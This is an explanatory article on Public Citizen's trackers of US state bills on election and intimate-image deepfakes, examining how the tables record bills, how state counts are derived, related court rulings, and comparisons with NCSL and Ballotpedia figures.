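# Public Citizen's trackers of state laws on election and intimate-image deepfakes

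## What the two trackers are and how they are kept up to date

Public Citizen is a US nonprofit consumer advocacy organization founded in 1971. In a comment to the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that regulates broadcasting, it said it had more than 500,000 members and supporters. One of its causes is regulating deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video of real people, made or altered with AI. It campaigns for state laws on deepfakes, offers legislators a model law (ready-made bill text), and keeps two public tables that track the progress of state deepfake bills.

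Public Citizen tracks state bills on deepfakes in two tables, "State Legislation on Deepfakes in Elections" (the election tracker) and "State Legislation on Intimate Deepfakes" (the intimate tracker). Both also list bills from the District of Columbia.

An election deepfake shows a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, in order to influence voters. Public Citizen describes it more narrowly on the election tracker's page, as content meant "to damage that candidate's reputation and deceive voters". Taken literally, that description excludes fakes that flatter a candidate, such as an invented celebrity endorsement. An intimate deepfake shows a real person nude or in a sexual act without that person's consent. The introduction to the intimate tracker mentions only sexual acts, but Public Citizen included nudity when it announced the tracker, and several listed bills concern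 apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

States define deepfakes differently. In *US States Struggle to Define “Deepfakes” and Related Terms*, the journalism researcher Williams (2024) compared the intimate-image laws that existed at the time. The Texas law, SB 1361, defined a deepfake as a video made with intent to deceive. Minnesota's law also covered sound recordings, photographs and other electronic images. California and Minnesota both required the fake to be realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. Williams concluded that, under the laws as of September 2024, a woman whose Instagram photo someone had turned into an explicit image would probably have legal recourse in California but not in Texas. But the intimate tracker has the same entries for Texas SB 1361 and California's AB 602, "Enacted" and "Everyone".

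### The path of a state bill

To understand the status column, readers need to know how a state bill becomes law. A legislator introduces the bill in one chamber of the legislature, usually the house or the senate. If that chamber passes it, the other considers it, and both have to agree on the same text, except in Nebraska, which has a single chamber. The bill then goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. "Enacted" means that the bill has become law. The law may not be in force today, since a court can strike it down, and some laws contain a sunset, a date on which they expire.

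A bill that has "passed" may still not become law. Louisiana's HB 154 passed in May 2024, but the governor vetoed it in June. Georgia's SB 9 passed the Senate and the House in March 2025 but failed in January 2026. Maryland's SB 361 passed both chambers in 2025 but failed that April. When a bill fails after passing both chambers, it is usually because they approved different versions and ran out of time to reconcile them.

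Bills usually fail because the legislative session ends before they pass, though some legislatures' rules let unfinished bills carry over into the following year. Nebraska's LB 615 carried over from 2025 and failed in April 2026. Some revived bills get new numbers. For example, the intimate-image tracker lists New Jersey's AB 1359 / SB 1159 as a carryover of A 1892 / S 976.

Each row is one bill number, and several rows often belong to a single attempt to legislate. In May 2026, Illinois legislators folded the deepfake provisions of four bills into HB 1832, an omnibus elections bill (one that bundles many measures), and the election tracker has a row for each of the five. Idaho's three rows from 2024 trace one proposal, which began as HB 426, came back as HB 565 and became law as HB 664. A bill can also lose its deepfake provision. Alaska's SB 64 passed both chambers only after legislators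 had removed the part about election deepfakes.

### The two launches

On November 20, 2023, Public Citizen (2023) announced the election tracker as a way to follow bills that "ban or require disclosure of political deepfakes". A prohibition bans certain deepfakes even when they are labeled, while a disclosure law allows a deepfake to circulate if it is labeled as made or altered with AI. The tracker's table has never had a column showing which kind of law each entry is.

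At the time, Public Citizen named only five states with laws (California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington) and four with pending bills (Illinois, Kentucky, New Jersey and New York). It also made clear in the announcement that it and its allies were working to pass those bills.

The intimate tracker followed in 2024. Public Citizen's copy of the announcement is undated, but Williams wrote on September 12 that the tracker had launched the previous week. It started much larger than the election tracker had. Public Citizen counted 136 proposals in 39 states, with laws in 23 states and nearly 30 bills still awaiting a vote or a governor's signature. In WFTV's *National tracker follows progressive on state regulations over intimate deepfakes*, Ilana Beller, who speaks for Public Citizen on both subjects, said the group wanted to see where legislators were acting and "where there still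 might be gaps".

### What a row records

Both tables give the state, the bill number and the bill's status. The announcement of the election tracker also promised a link to each bill, which matters because neither table summarizes what a bill would do. Some bills that cover both subjects appear in both tables. The entries for one of them, Missouri's SB 1012 from the 2026 session, show how the formats differ.

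| | Election tracker | Intimate tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | State, bill number, status | State, bill number, status, "Who is covered?" |
| Status of Missouri SB 1012 | "Introduced Jan 2026, Passed Senate May 2026, Failed May 2026" | "Passed Senate, Failed" |
| Coverage of Missouri SB 1012 | No column | "Everyone" |
| Contact for corrections | Ilana Beller | Ilana Beller |

The election tracker gives the month for most stages, so a single copy shows which laws date from a given year. The intimate-image tracker gives no dates, so readers can't tell from it alone whether a state acted in 2019 or last month.

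The missing dates cause a second difficulty, because legislatures reuse bill numbers. Connecticut has two rows for SB 2 in the intimate tracker, both marked "Failed" and "Everyone", with nothing to tell them apart. South Carolina has two rows for H 3058, one enacted and one failed, but Public Citizen added "(2023/2024)" to the failed bill. Numbers also repeat across the two trackers. Maryland's HB 145 was already listed as failed in the intimate tracker in October 2025, so it is a different bill from the HB 145 in the election tracker, which dates from January 2026. Anyone looking up a bill from the intimate tracker needs to find its legislative session before searching for its number.

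The "Who is covered?" column mostly records whose images a bill protects. "Everyone" means adults and children, and "Minors only" means that adults are not protected. A few bills are labeled "Broad", with a note in some rows that they cover all non-consensual deepfakes, sexual or otherwise. Other entries indicate who has to comply. "Platform requirements" marks bills that put duties on online services, and "Ban nudification apps" marks bills against software that makes fake nudes. Minnesota's HF 1606, now enacted, has the "Ban nudification apps" label, so a count of the "Everyone" rows would miss it.

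The election tracker has no equivalent column, though Public Citizen sometimes adds a remark to a row. Pennsylvania's HB 486 has the note "Audio deepfakes only", and Vermont's failed H 846 has "Platform Requirements". If a row has no such remark, readers have to read the bill to find out what it covers.

### How often the tables change

When Public Citizen launched the intimate-image tracker, it promised to update it frequently as bills progressed. In a release during the 2025 legislative session, Public Citizen (2025) described both tables as "updated regularly". It gave no schedule in either case, but each page ends with a "Last updated" line, and copies saved on different dates show what changed.

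The earliest pair of copies is from the fall of 2024. Between the copies Public Citizen dated September 25 and October 15, the election tracker grew from 95 rows to 96. The new row was a Maine bill that had failed in November 2020, so Public Citizen was still adding older bills. The more important change was to Delaware's HB 316, which went from "Passed June 2024" to "Enacted October 2024" after the governor signed it. Public Citizen publicized the signing in *Twenty States Enact Laws to Regulate Political Deepfakes* (2024) and had updated the table by the middle of the month.

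By 2026 the election tracker had doubled in length. Public Citizen dated one copy June 15, 2, 2026, and another October 21. Over those four months, when most legislatures were out of session, it added four rows, for a total of 193, and changed the status of six bills. Five of the six had failed, three in Massachusetts and two in North Carolina. The sixth, California's AB 502, appeared in June as a bill that the legislature had moved to its inactive list the previous September, but by October it was law.

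A copy of the table can become badly out of date in that time, as the Massachusetts entries show. In June the table listed two Massachusetts bills, H 5093 and H 5094, that had passed the House and were still pending. By October it listed both as "Failed July 2026", and the state's only pending entry was a new bill, H 5699, with the note "Section 29 and onward", which refers to one part of a longer bill. Legislators had introduced H 5699 in October, so Public Citizen added it within three weeks.

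These copies suggest that Public Citizen usually records new laws within weeks. Louisiana's HB 459, enacted in June 2026, was in the table by June 15. The record for other bills is less complete and up to date, and a recent date at the foot of the page does not mean that someone has just checked every row. Virginia's SB 141 failed in March 2026 but was missing from the June copy. New York's S 9678, which the table now lists as enacted in June 2024, was in neither of the copies from that fall. New Jersey's A 2819 has had the same entry, "Introduced May 2023 as A 5511", since at least September 2024. Two other New Jersey bills from the same session are now marked "Failed Jan 2026", so A 2819 has very probably failed too.

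Rows can also disappear from a tracker. New Jersey's S 2544 was in the election tracker in 2024 but is missing from the 2026 copies. It is now in the intimate-image tracker, listed with A 3540 as an enacted law.

There is less evidence of how often the intimate-image tracker is updated. Public Citizen dated one copy October 20, 2025, and another October 5, 2026. Comparing them reveals many edits, but not whether they were made weekly or in a few large batches. The table grew from about 270 rows to nearly 300. Missouri went from six bills, all failed, to thirteen, two of them enacted. Alaska gained its first row for an enacted law, which covers only minors, and a Washington bill that had passed only the Senate became law. The status column has no dates, so readers can tell from the table that these laws are new only by comparing it with an older copy.

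Public Citizen also revises its earlier judgments. In October 2025, the intimate-image tracker described an enacted Tennessee law, H 0769 / S 0741, as covering everyone. A year later, the tracker still listed the law as enacted but labeled it "Minors only", with no note in the row about the change. This may be a correction, since both pages invite readers to write to Beller about errors. Two people who count the same column a year apart can therefore get different results for a law that has not been amended.

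Public Citizen revises the text above the tables much less often than the tables. As of October 2026, the election tracker's page still has the statement that state legislatures "are starting to pass urgently needed legislation", which also appears in the announcement of November 2023, when five states had laws. The sentence about bipartisan support in every state that has passed such legislation also dates from that announcement, so the "Last updated" date doesn't show how old this text is.

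## Counting the states with election deepfake laws

As of November 9, 2026, Public Citizen's election tracker shows 31 states with election deepfake laws. The page gives no total, so readers have to work it out from the rows.

The table then had 194 rows, 43 of them marked "Enacted". California had six of these, and Arizona, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New York and Rhode Island had two each, so the 43 rows covered 33 states. The District of Columbia had no enacted row.

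Two of the 33 states no longer have the law that put them on the list. Massachusetts's law had a sunset clause. According to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, the state enacted it on November 20, 2024, about two weeks after the presidential election, and it expired on February 1, 2025. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026. Public Citizen notes both events in the status column. Without these two states, the count is 31.

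The table below sorts the 33 states by the date of each state's first enacted law in the tracker and compares the running total with the totals Public Citizen has announced.

| Period | States with their first enacted row | Running total | Announced total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas, Washington | 5 | 5 |
| January to mid-May 2024 | Alabama, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Mississippi, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin | 15 | 15 |
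| Late May to October 2024 | Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Hawaii, New Hampshire | 20 | 20 |
| November 2024 | Massachusetts | 21 | |
| January to May 2025 | Kentucky, Montana, North Dakota, South Dakota | 25 | 25 |
| June 2025 to May 2026 | Maine, Maryland, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont | 32 | 30 |
| June 2026 | Louisiana | 33 | |

### Public Citizen's announced totals

Public Citizen's early totals match the rows in its tracker. In May 2024, Public Citizen (2024) announced that Alabama had become the 15th state with a law, and that ten of the 15 had acted in the previous four months. Arizona and Colorado also have rows from May 2024, so this total matches only if they acted after Alabama. Delaware became the 20th state that October, and Massachusetts the 21st in November. Ballotpedia also counted 21 states in January 2025.

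When Montana acted in May 2025, Public Citizen announced in *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* that half of all states "now have laws on the books". The rows add up to 25 only if Massachusetts is included, but its law had expired three months earlier, so only 24 states still had a law on the books.

A year later, in *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, Public Citizen called Maryland the 30th state, but the running total from the tracker's rows was 32 at that point. Public Citizen did not list the 30 states or mention a change of method. It had most likely stopped counting Massachusetts and Hawaii, the two states whose rows carry a note that the law is no longer in effect, though leaving out a different pair would give the same total.

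If the inference is right, the two announcements can't be used to measure growth. The table shows that seven states passed their first law between May 2025 and May 2026, but the announced totals rose by only five, from 25 to 30.

In early 2025, Public Citizen also gave a figure for the 2024 session alone, writing in *In New Legislative Sessions, State Legislators Push for Bipartisan AI Regulations* (2025) that "18 states enacted laws." The table confirms this, but only 16 of the 18 were new to the list. The other two were California, which added three laws in September 2024, and Minnesota, which amended its 2023 law. Adding the 18 to the five states that already had laws gives 23, which is two too many because it counts California and Minnesota twice.

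### Rows that are easy to misread

Some bills, including Alaska's SB 64 and now Massachusetts's H 5700, passed without their deepfake provisions. Between the October 21 and November 9, 2026 copies of the tracker, legislators replaced H 5699, previously the only pending Massachusetts entry, with H 5700. Both chambers passed H 5700, but Public Citizen's note reads "Deepfake removed", so, like SB 64, it does not add a state to the count.

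Illinois's status is unresolved. The row for HB 1832, the elections omnibus, shows that legislators merged deepfake provisions into the bill, but it lists no vote, signature or failure. Public Citizen usually records new laws within weeks, so HB 1832 had probably not become law by November. Illinois shouldn't be counted without checking the bill's history on the legislature's website. If the bill becomes law with the deepfake provisions intact, the count will rise to 32.

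Virginia has no enacted row. Both chambers passed SB 775 and HB 2479 in February 2025, but the governor vetoed both in March. SB 141 passed both chambers in 2026 but still failed. A candidate there may still have a legal remedy. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that some states give people a property-like right in their own voice and likeness, and it names Virginia as a state where a candidate depicted in an AI imitation could sue on that basis. Such laws aren't specific to elections, so a count of election deepfake laws can miss them.

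Pennsylvania raises the opposite problem, because its one enacted law may not be an election law. Public Citizen lists SB 649 as enacted in July 2025 without describing its content. The Pennsylvania House passed a separate bill, HB 811, in June 2025, which is still pending, and a senator introduced SB 1332 in May 2026. This continued work on election bills suggests that SB 649 is a broader law that didn't fully address election deepfakes. The comparison below with another organization's count also supports this interpretation. Leaving Pennsylvania out would reduce the total from 31 to 30, so an exact count requires checking the text of SB 649.

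A few rows, including one in Arizona and two in Hawaii, have the status "Incorporated into passed bill". These bills became part of laws that have their own rows, so they would inflate a count of laws but not a count of states.

### Court rulings

Federal judges have ruled against election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. Public Citizen has added a note only to Hawaii's row.

#### California

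On September 17, 2024, the day California's governor signed AB 2839 and AB 2655, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies with AI, sued to block both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble later brought their own challenges, which the court combined with his.

AB 2839 prohibited knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content with malice in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterward. On October 2, 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law while the case continued, but left in place a part about audio. He accepted that deepfakes pose significant risks but wrote that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". On August 29, 2025, he permanently barred the state from enforcing AB 2839, ruling that it violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. California appealed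 that September.

AB 2655 required large platforms to block some deceptive election content and label other content as fake. In an order dated August 20, 2025, Mendez ruled against it on different grounds, holding that it conflicted with Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He didn't decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. The order bars California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble, the two platforms that had sued.

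Press accounts often treat the two rulings as one. For example, Curi and Deehan (2026) reported in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* that courts had struck down California's and Hawaii's laws on First Amendment grounds, but of the two California laws, only AB 2839 was struck down on those grounds, not AB 2655.

The election tracker still lists both laws as "Enacted", with no note. California belongs in the count anyway, because the rulings left another law, AB 2355, in place. It requires political committees to label ads that they have generated or substantially altered with AI, as WashU Law's *Political Media* explains. The law took effect in January 2025.

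#### Hawaii

Hawaii had only one enacted law, SB 2687, which became Act 191. It banned recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" when doing so risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The law applied from February of each even-numbered year until the general election. A first offense was a petty misdemeanor, and an offense committed with intent to cause violence was a felony.

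Media with a disclaimer were exempt, but only under strict conditions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A video had to display the disclaimer throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Anyone who altered existing footage also had to cite the original.

The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics, challenged the law in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. O'Brien wanted to share AI-generated images mocking the governor, including one of Donald Trump endorsing him, without a disclaimer. On January 30, 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for them and permanently barred the state from enforcing the law, three days before its restrictions were due to resume for the 2026 elections. The Washington Times (2026) reported that she found the law discriminated by content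 and speaker and restricted protected political speech.

In 2026, Hawaii passed a law against deepfakes in advertisements made without the subject's consent, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*. The law doesn't specifically regulate elections, and the election tracker doesn't list it.

#### Minnesota and Montana

Minnesota's law has survived so far, but no ruling has settled whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake within 90 days of an election with intent to harm a candidate or influence the result. X sued the state in 2025. That December, Judge Laura Provinzino rejected X's argument that Section 230 overrides the law but did not address its First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The ruling was based on standing, which requires a plaintiff to show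 a real risk of harm. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reported that X had not shown that the law could harm it.

A federal appeals panel declined in February 2026 to block the law in a separate challenge by Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, and others. This account comes from a news report reposted on a forum (RandySF, 2026, *Minnesota law restricting deepfakes close to elections holds up in federal court*), so it's worth checking against the court's opinion before citing it.

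Montana's SB 25 requires disclaimers on AI-generated ads that run within 60 days of an election and depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or deceive voters. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably violates the First Amendment. She barred the state from enforcing it against the former state lawmaker Dan Bartel and his political action committee, who had sued, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The order protects only them, so Montana still belongs in the count, but almost two months later the tracker's row for Montana does not show the ruling.

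### Comparison with the NCSL

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which provides nonpartisan research to legislators and their staff, keeps its own list. In June 2026 it counted 31 states with election deepfake laws, and laws were in effect in 29 of them, all but California and Hawaii.

Public Citizen's table also gives 31, but the two lists differ. The NCSL's includes Hawaii and the election tracker's does not, so the tracker must count another state that the NCSL leaves out.

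An earlier NCSL list helps identify it. *Deepfakes in Elections* (Kuckuk, 2025), a June 2025 presentation to Utah legislators for the NCSL, lists 25 states. Idaho's abbreviation appears twice, and the second is almost certainly a slip for Indiana. Apart from Massachusetts, which is not on the list, these are the same states that had enacted rows in the election tracker at that date. The 25 states Public Citizen had announced the month before were a different set, because they had to include Massachusetts and the announcement came before Nevada's law.

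Since then, the election tracker has added Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana. Adding all seven would have brought the NCSL's count to 32, but it listed 31. Pennsylvania is the most likely omission, given the doubts about SB 649. Louisiana is also possible because its law was only weeks old when the NCSL published its count. In either case, the two lists of 31 probably have 30 states in common.

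The NCSL's figure of 29 states with laws in effect excludes California because the courts have blocked its main deepfake law, although AB 2355 is still in force. Including California would make the total 30. The total depends on whether the count covers only each state's main deepfake law or any law it has on the subject.

Other organizations use different criteria. WashU Law's list of political media laws includes New Jersey's A 3540, which sets criminal penalties for making or sharing deepfakes. Public Citizen lists that law only in its intimate-image tracker, and the NCSL's 2025 list omits New Jersey. The policy-tracking company MultiState also counted 31 states in July 2026, in *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Like the NCSL, it included states whose laws courts had blocked.

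### Disclosure laws and prohibitions

A count of states with election deepfake laws combines laws that work very differently. Of the 31 states in the NCSL's count, 28 had disclosure laws and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) had prohibitions, according to *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), an article by an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver.

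Maryland's prohibition applies only to people who act knowingly or recklessly, with an intent such as influencing how someone votes. The law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, so misleading people about a candidate isn't automatically a violation.

Classifying the laws takes some judgment. MultiState lists Oregon as a fourth state that prohibits deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer, but the NCSL put Oregon among the disclosure states in 2025. Blackburn, reporting for CNN in 2024, also described the law as a disclosure requirement. A reporter counting the states that ban election deepfakes therefore needs to name the source of the classification or read Oregon's SB 1571.

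The election tracker also doesn't show when a law applies, so two states marked "Enacted" can protect voters for very different lengths of time. Maryland's prohibition is in force all year, while Texas's covers only the 30 days before an election. Most states with a time limit use 90 days, according to MultiState.

Penalties vary just as widely, and the table doesn't record them either. In Maryland, a conviction can bring up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. Louisiana's maximum is two years and $2,000, for violators who damage a candidate's reputation or deceive voters. Colorado's minimum civil penalty is 10% of what the violator paid to promote the deepfake, or $100 per violation if there was no paid promotion, according to the Montana Legislature's *AI Elections Penalties*, a comparison of state laws.

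Some laws also exclude certain elections. Louisiana's HB 459 doesn't apply to candidates for federal office, so a deepfake of someone running for Congress needs no label under that law.

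## Counting the states with intimate deepfake laws

In October 2025, Public Citizen's tracker of intimate deepfake laws listed 44 states with enacted laws covering everyone and two, Mississippi and West Virginia, with laws covering only minors. Alaska, Missouri, New Mexico and Ohio had no enacted law. Alaska and Missouri have since passed laws, bringing the 2026 total to 48 states with some kind of intimate deepfake law. Probably 45 of those states have laws that cover everyone.

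### What the coverage column does to the count

The number of states depends on the "Who is covered?" column. The copy dated October 20, 2025, has 96 rows marked as enacted, which Public Citizen labels as follows.

| Label | Enacted rows | States with such a row |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64 | 44 |
| Minors only | 30 | 23 |
| Platform requirements | 2 | 2 |
| Broad (all non-consensual deepfakes) | 0 | 0 |

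A state can appear in more than one row. Of the 23 states with a minors-only law, 21 also have a law that covers everyone, and the other two are Mississippi and West Virginia. Counting the states with any enacted law therefore gives 46, while counting only those with an enacted "Everyone" row gives 44, which is the figure to use in a story about adult victims.

The other two labels don't change the total. The platform laws are California's AB 621 and Florida's HB 1161, and both states also have laws covering everyone. The four "Broad" bills, in Maryland, New Mexico, New York and North Dakota, all failed.

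Thirty of the 44 states have only one enacted row labeled "Everyone", so a single correction could remove any of them from the count. When Public Citizen relabeled Tennessee's H 0769 / S 0741, the state stayed in the count because it also had HB 1299 / SB 1346, which was labeled "Everyone" in the 2025 copy.

Laws with the same label can give victims very different remedies. California's AB 602 and the two laws Illinois passed in 2023 let victims sue but carry no criminal penalties, while Texas, New York and Minnesota made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). The tracker labels all of these laws "Everyone".

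The "minors only" category is just as broad. Arizona's HB 2678 applies when an image depicts an actual minor, but Texas's SB 20 also covers explicit images of children who don't exist, as WashU Law's *Explicit Images* explains. An image of an invented child isn't a deepfake in the usual sense and is harder to ban. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal child pornography law as too broad, and WashU Law notes that laws like SB 20 may raise the same concern.

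Some of the tracker's labels are open to dispute. MultiState describes Louisiana's SB 175 as a law specifically protecting minors, but the tracker labels it "Everyone". Louisiana stays in the count of 44 either way, because another of its laws, SB 6, is also labeled "Everyone".

### Duplicate and undated rows

Filtering the table in a spreadsheet for rows whose status is exactly "Enacted" gives 43 states and leaves out Kansas. The state's only enacted row, HB 2183, has the status "Passed Senate, Passed House, Incorporated into SB 186, Enacted". A search for rows that contain the word "Enacted" includes it.

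Florida's HB 757 appears three times, twice as enacted and once as failed. One enacted row has the note "sub for SB 1180", meaning legislators substituted the House bill for a matching Senate bill, so the two enacted rows are probably the same law. The failed row is probably a bill from another session with the same number, but the table has no dates to confirm it. Florida belongs in the count regardless, since it has other enacted laws covering everyone. The duplicates matter more for a count of laws, because the 96 enacted rows can't be assumed to be 96 separate laws.

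Oregon's HB 2230 also has two rows, both listed as failed. One is labeled "Minors only" and the other "Everyone". The rows could be for bills from different sessions, or Public Citizen could have entered one bill twice with different labels.

A few entries are hard to look up or conflict with other sources. The bill number given for one South Dakota law is "22-21-4", which looks like a section of the state's legal code. Public Citizen lists Georgia's SB 466 as failed, while WashU Law says it took effect in July 2024. Georgia is counted because of a different law, SB 78, but it would be worth checking the status of SB 466 on the legislature's website before citing it.

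Texas has 18 rows, more than any other state. Eleven of the bills failed, the governor vetoed one, and six became law. Legislators often file competing bills on the same subject, even if only one can pass. The six laws do different things. SB 1361, from 2023, concerns explicit videos, and three others amend or add to the laws on child sexual abuse material. SB 441, in effect since September 2025, concerns "sexually explicit material", according to WashU Law's title for it. It may therefore close the gap that Williams found in 2024 for a woman whose photograph someone had turned into an explicit image.

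The sixth law, Texas's HB 581, makes operators of deepfake tools civilly liable when the deepfakes depict minors. Public Citizen labels it "Minors only" and California's AB 621 "Platform requirements", so a reader searching for laws that regulate companies would find the California law but miss the Texas one.

### Comparison with Ballotpedia

On January 9, 2026, Ballotpedia counted 46 states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, two more than the 44 in Public Citizen's "Everyone" category. Ballotpedia includes laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, so its count covers states that protect only minors. The comparable figure from Public Citizen's tracker is also 46, the number of states with at least one enacted law listed.

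The two lists almost certainly contained the same 46 states. Early in 2026, only Alaska, Missouri and Ohio had no deepfake law of any kind, according to Ballotpedia's *15 Deepfake Bills Enacted So Far This Year*. New Mexico had a law on election deepfakes but none on intimate deepfakes. These are the same four states for which the tracker lists no enacted law.

By July 30, 2026, the number of states with intimate deepfake laws had risen to 48, Ryan reported in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026) for Ballotpedia. Only Ohio and New Mexico still had no such law, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026), so the two additions were Missouri and Alaska.

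Missouri's governor signed HB 2273 on April 7, 2026. Among other changes, the law revises the penalties for sharing, or threatening to share, digitally created or altered sexual images, according to the Missouri Governor's Office's *Governor Kehoe Signs Three Bills into Law*. That description isn't limited to images of minors, so Missouri is probably the 45th state with a law covering everyone.

Alaska's law is narrower. On May 20, the last day of the regular session, legislators passed HB 239, a large crime bill that criminalizes AI-generated child sexual abuse material, KTOO (2026) reported. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists June 18 as the enactment date. A separate bill on sexual deepfakes of adults was still in committee when the session ended, according to the legal website Recording Law. The outcomes of the two bills are consistent with the "Minors only" label on Alaska's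 new row in Public Citizen's table.

The count of 45 states covering everyone and three covering only minors is correct only if Mississippi and West Virginia did not pass broader laws in 2026. If either did, it would move from the minors-only group to the group covering everyone, and the total would still be 48.

Ballotpedia also counts the states that have addressed both child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults. Its count was 18 in January 2026 and 36 in July. These figures aren't reliable evidence of growth, because 18 more states are unlikely to have passed the missing laws in seven months. Ballotpedia probably either changed how it classifies laws or published an outdated figure in January.

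### How much of the growth came from new laws

Public Citizen counted 23 states with intimate deepfake laws when it launched the tracker in September 2024. It next gave a breakdown in May 2025, when Oklahoma's governor approved HB 1364. Its *Two-Thirds of States Enact Bills Protecting Public from Deepfake Porn* said that two-thirds of states had laws protecting the general public and that four more protected only minors. Two-thirds of 50 is 33 or 34, so the total was 37 or 38.

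| Date | Source | Covering everyone | Minors only | Any law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Public Citizen | Not given | Not given | 23 |
| January 2025 | Ballotpedia | Not given | Not given | 32 |
| May 2025 | Public Citizen | 33 or 34 | 4 | 37 or 38 |
| July 2025 | Ballotpedia | Not given | Not given | 45 |
| October 2025 | Rows in the tracker | 44 | 2 | 46 |
| January 2026 | Ballotpedia | Not given | Not given | 46 |
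| July 2026 | Ballotpedia | Not given | Not given | 48 |

Public Citizen's total doubled from 23 to 46 in 13 months, but not all of the 23 additional states had passed new laws. Ballotpedia's list, which matched the tracker's by January 2026, had 32 states at the start of 2025. This suggests that roughly 14 of the 46 passed their first law during 2025. One was West Virginia, whose law took effect in July.

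The other nine states already had a law by January 2025. Few legislatures meet in the fall, so most of these laws had probably been enacted before the tracker launched, and Public Citizen either had not found them or did not count them. Pennsylvania may be an exception, since its SB 1213 took effect in late December 2024. On this estimate, about three-fifths of the increase came from new laws and most of the rest from older ones.

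MultiState's dates for state laws also suggest that 23 was low. It names nine states that had acted by the end of 2023, beginning with Virginia and California in 2019, and says that 22 states passed laws in 2024. Some states are in both groups, so the total is less than 31, but it could still be considerably more than 23.

Most of the increase after Oklahoma's law came quickly. Ballotpedia counted 45 states with such laws by July 10, 2025, and its *State of Deepfake Legislation* (2025) found that 42 of the 64 deepfake laws passed that year concerned sexually explicit material. The number of states protecting only minors fell from four to two over the summer and early fall, while the total rose.

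Old totals can keep circulating without a date. The Alaska Legislature's *Non-Consensual Intimate Deepfakes*, an undated set of slides that links to Public Citizen's model law, gives a total of 30 states "+ 1 more just passed". That total places the slides between the launch and the Oklahoma announcement.

### The Take It Down Act

The tracker lists state bills, so it doesn't show the protection that federal law provides everywhere, including in Ohio and New Mexico. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to accept reports of such images and remove the images within 48 hours. Some states, including Florida and Utah, have their own removal requirements.

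The act does not override state laws on intimate deepfakes, according to WashU Law. It also doesn't give victims the right to sue the person who made or shared the image, so for that they largely depend on state law, which varies. Illinois created a right to sue in 2023. Missouri's HB 1887 would have done the same, but it died in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *MO HB1887*. The coverage column doesn't show whether victims can sue, so "Everyone" doesn't mean that they can.

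### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The coverage labels fit some newer laws poorly, such as Minnesota's HF 1606. Most intimate deepfake laws punish people who make or share images. HF 1606, enacted on May 7, 2026, instead prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026) described it as the first outright ban of its kind, although Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services.

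The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows someone to use such a tool, and victims can sue for damages. Kosseff explains in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (2026) that the law imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it didn't know about or intend the violation.

HF 1606 protects everyone's images, but Public Citizen's label for it, "Ban nudification apps", describes what the law prohibits rather than whom it protects. The law may also reach beyond intimate deepfakes, since Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* criticized the legislature for not limiting the ban to non-consensual uses.

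Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued Minnesota on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban violates the First Amendment and that the definition of "intimate part" is too broad because it includes body parts people routinely show in public, Fortune (2026) reported. Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the law. In the September ruling, he found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm and had waited too long to seek emergency relief, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

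On October 2, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put HF 1606 on hold while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it reveals little about how the court will rule on the First Amendment question. The October 5 copy of the tracker correctly lists the law as enacted, but the state can't currently enforce it.

Minnesota counts either way, because HF 1370 has covered everyone since 2023. The label would matter in a state without an older law. If Ohio or New Mexico passed only a ban like Minnesota's, a count of the "Everyone" rows would omit that state, even though the law protected both adults and children.

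## Weighing the campaign behind the trackers and citing their figures

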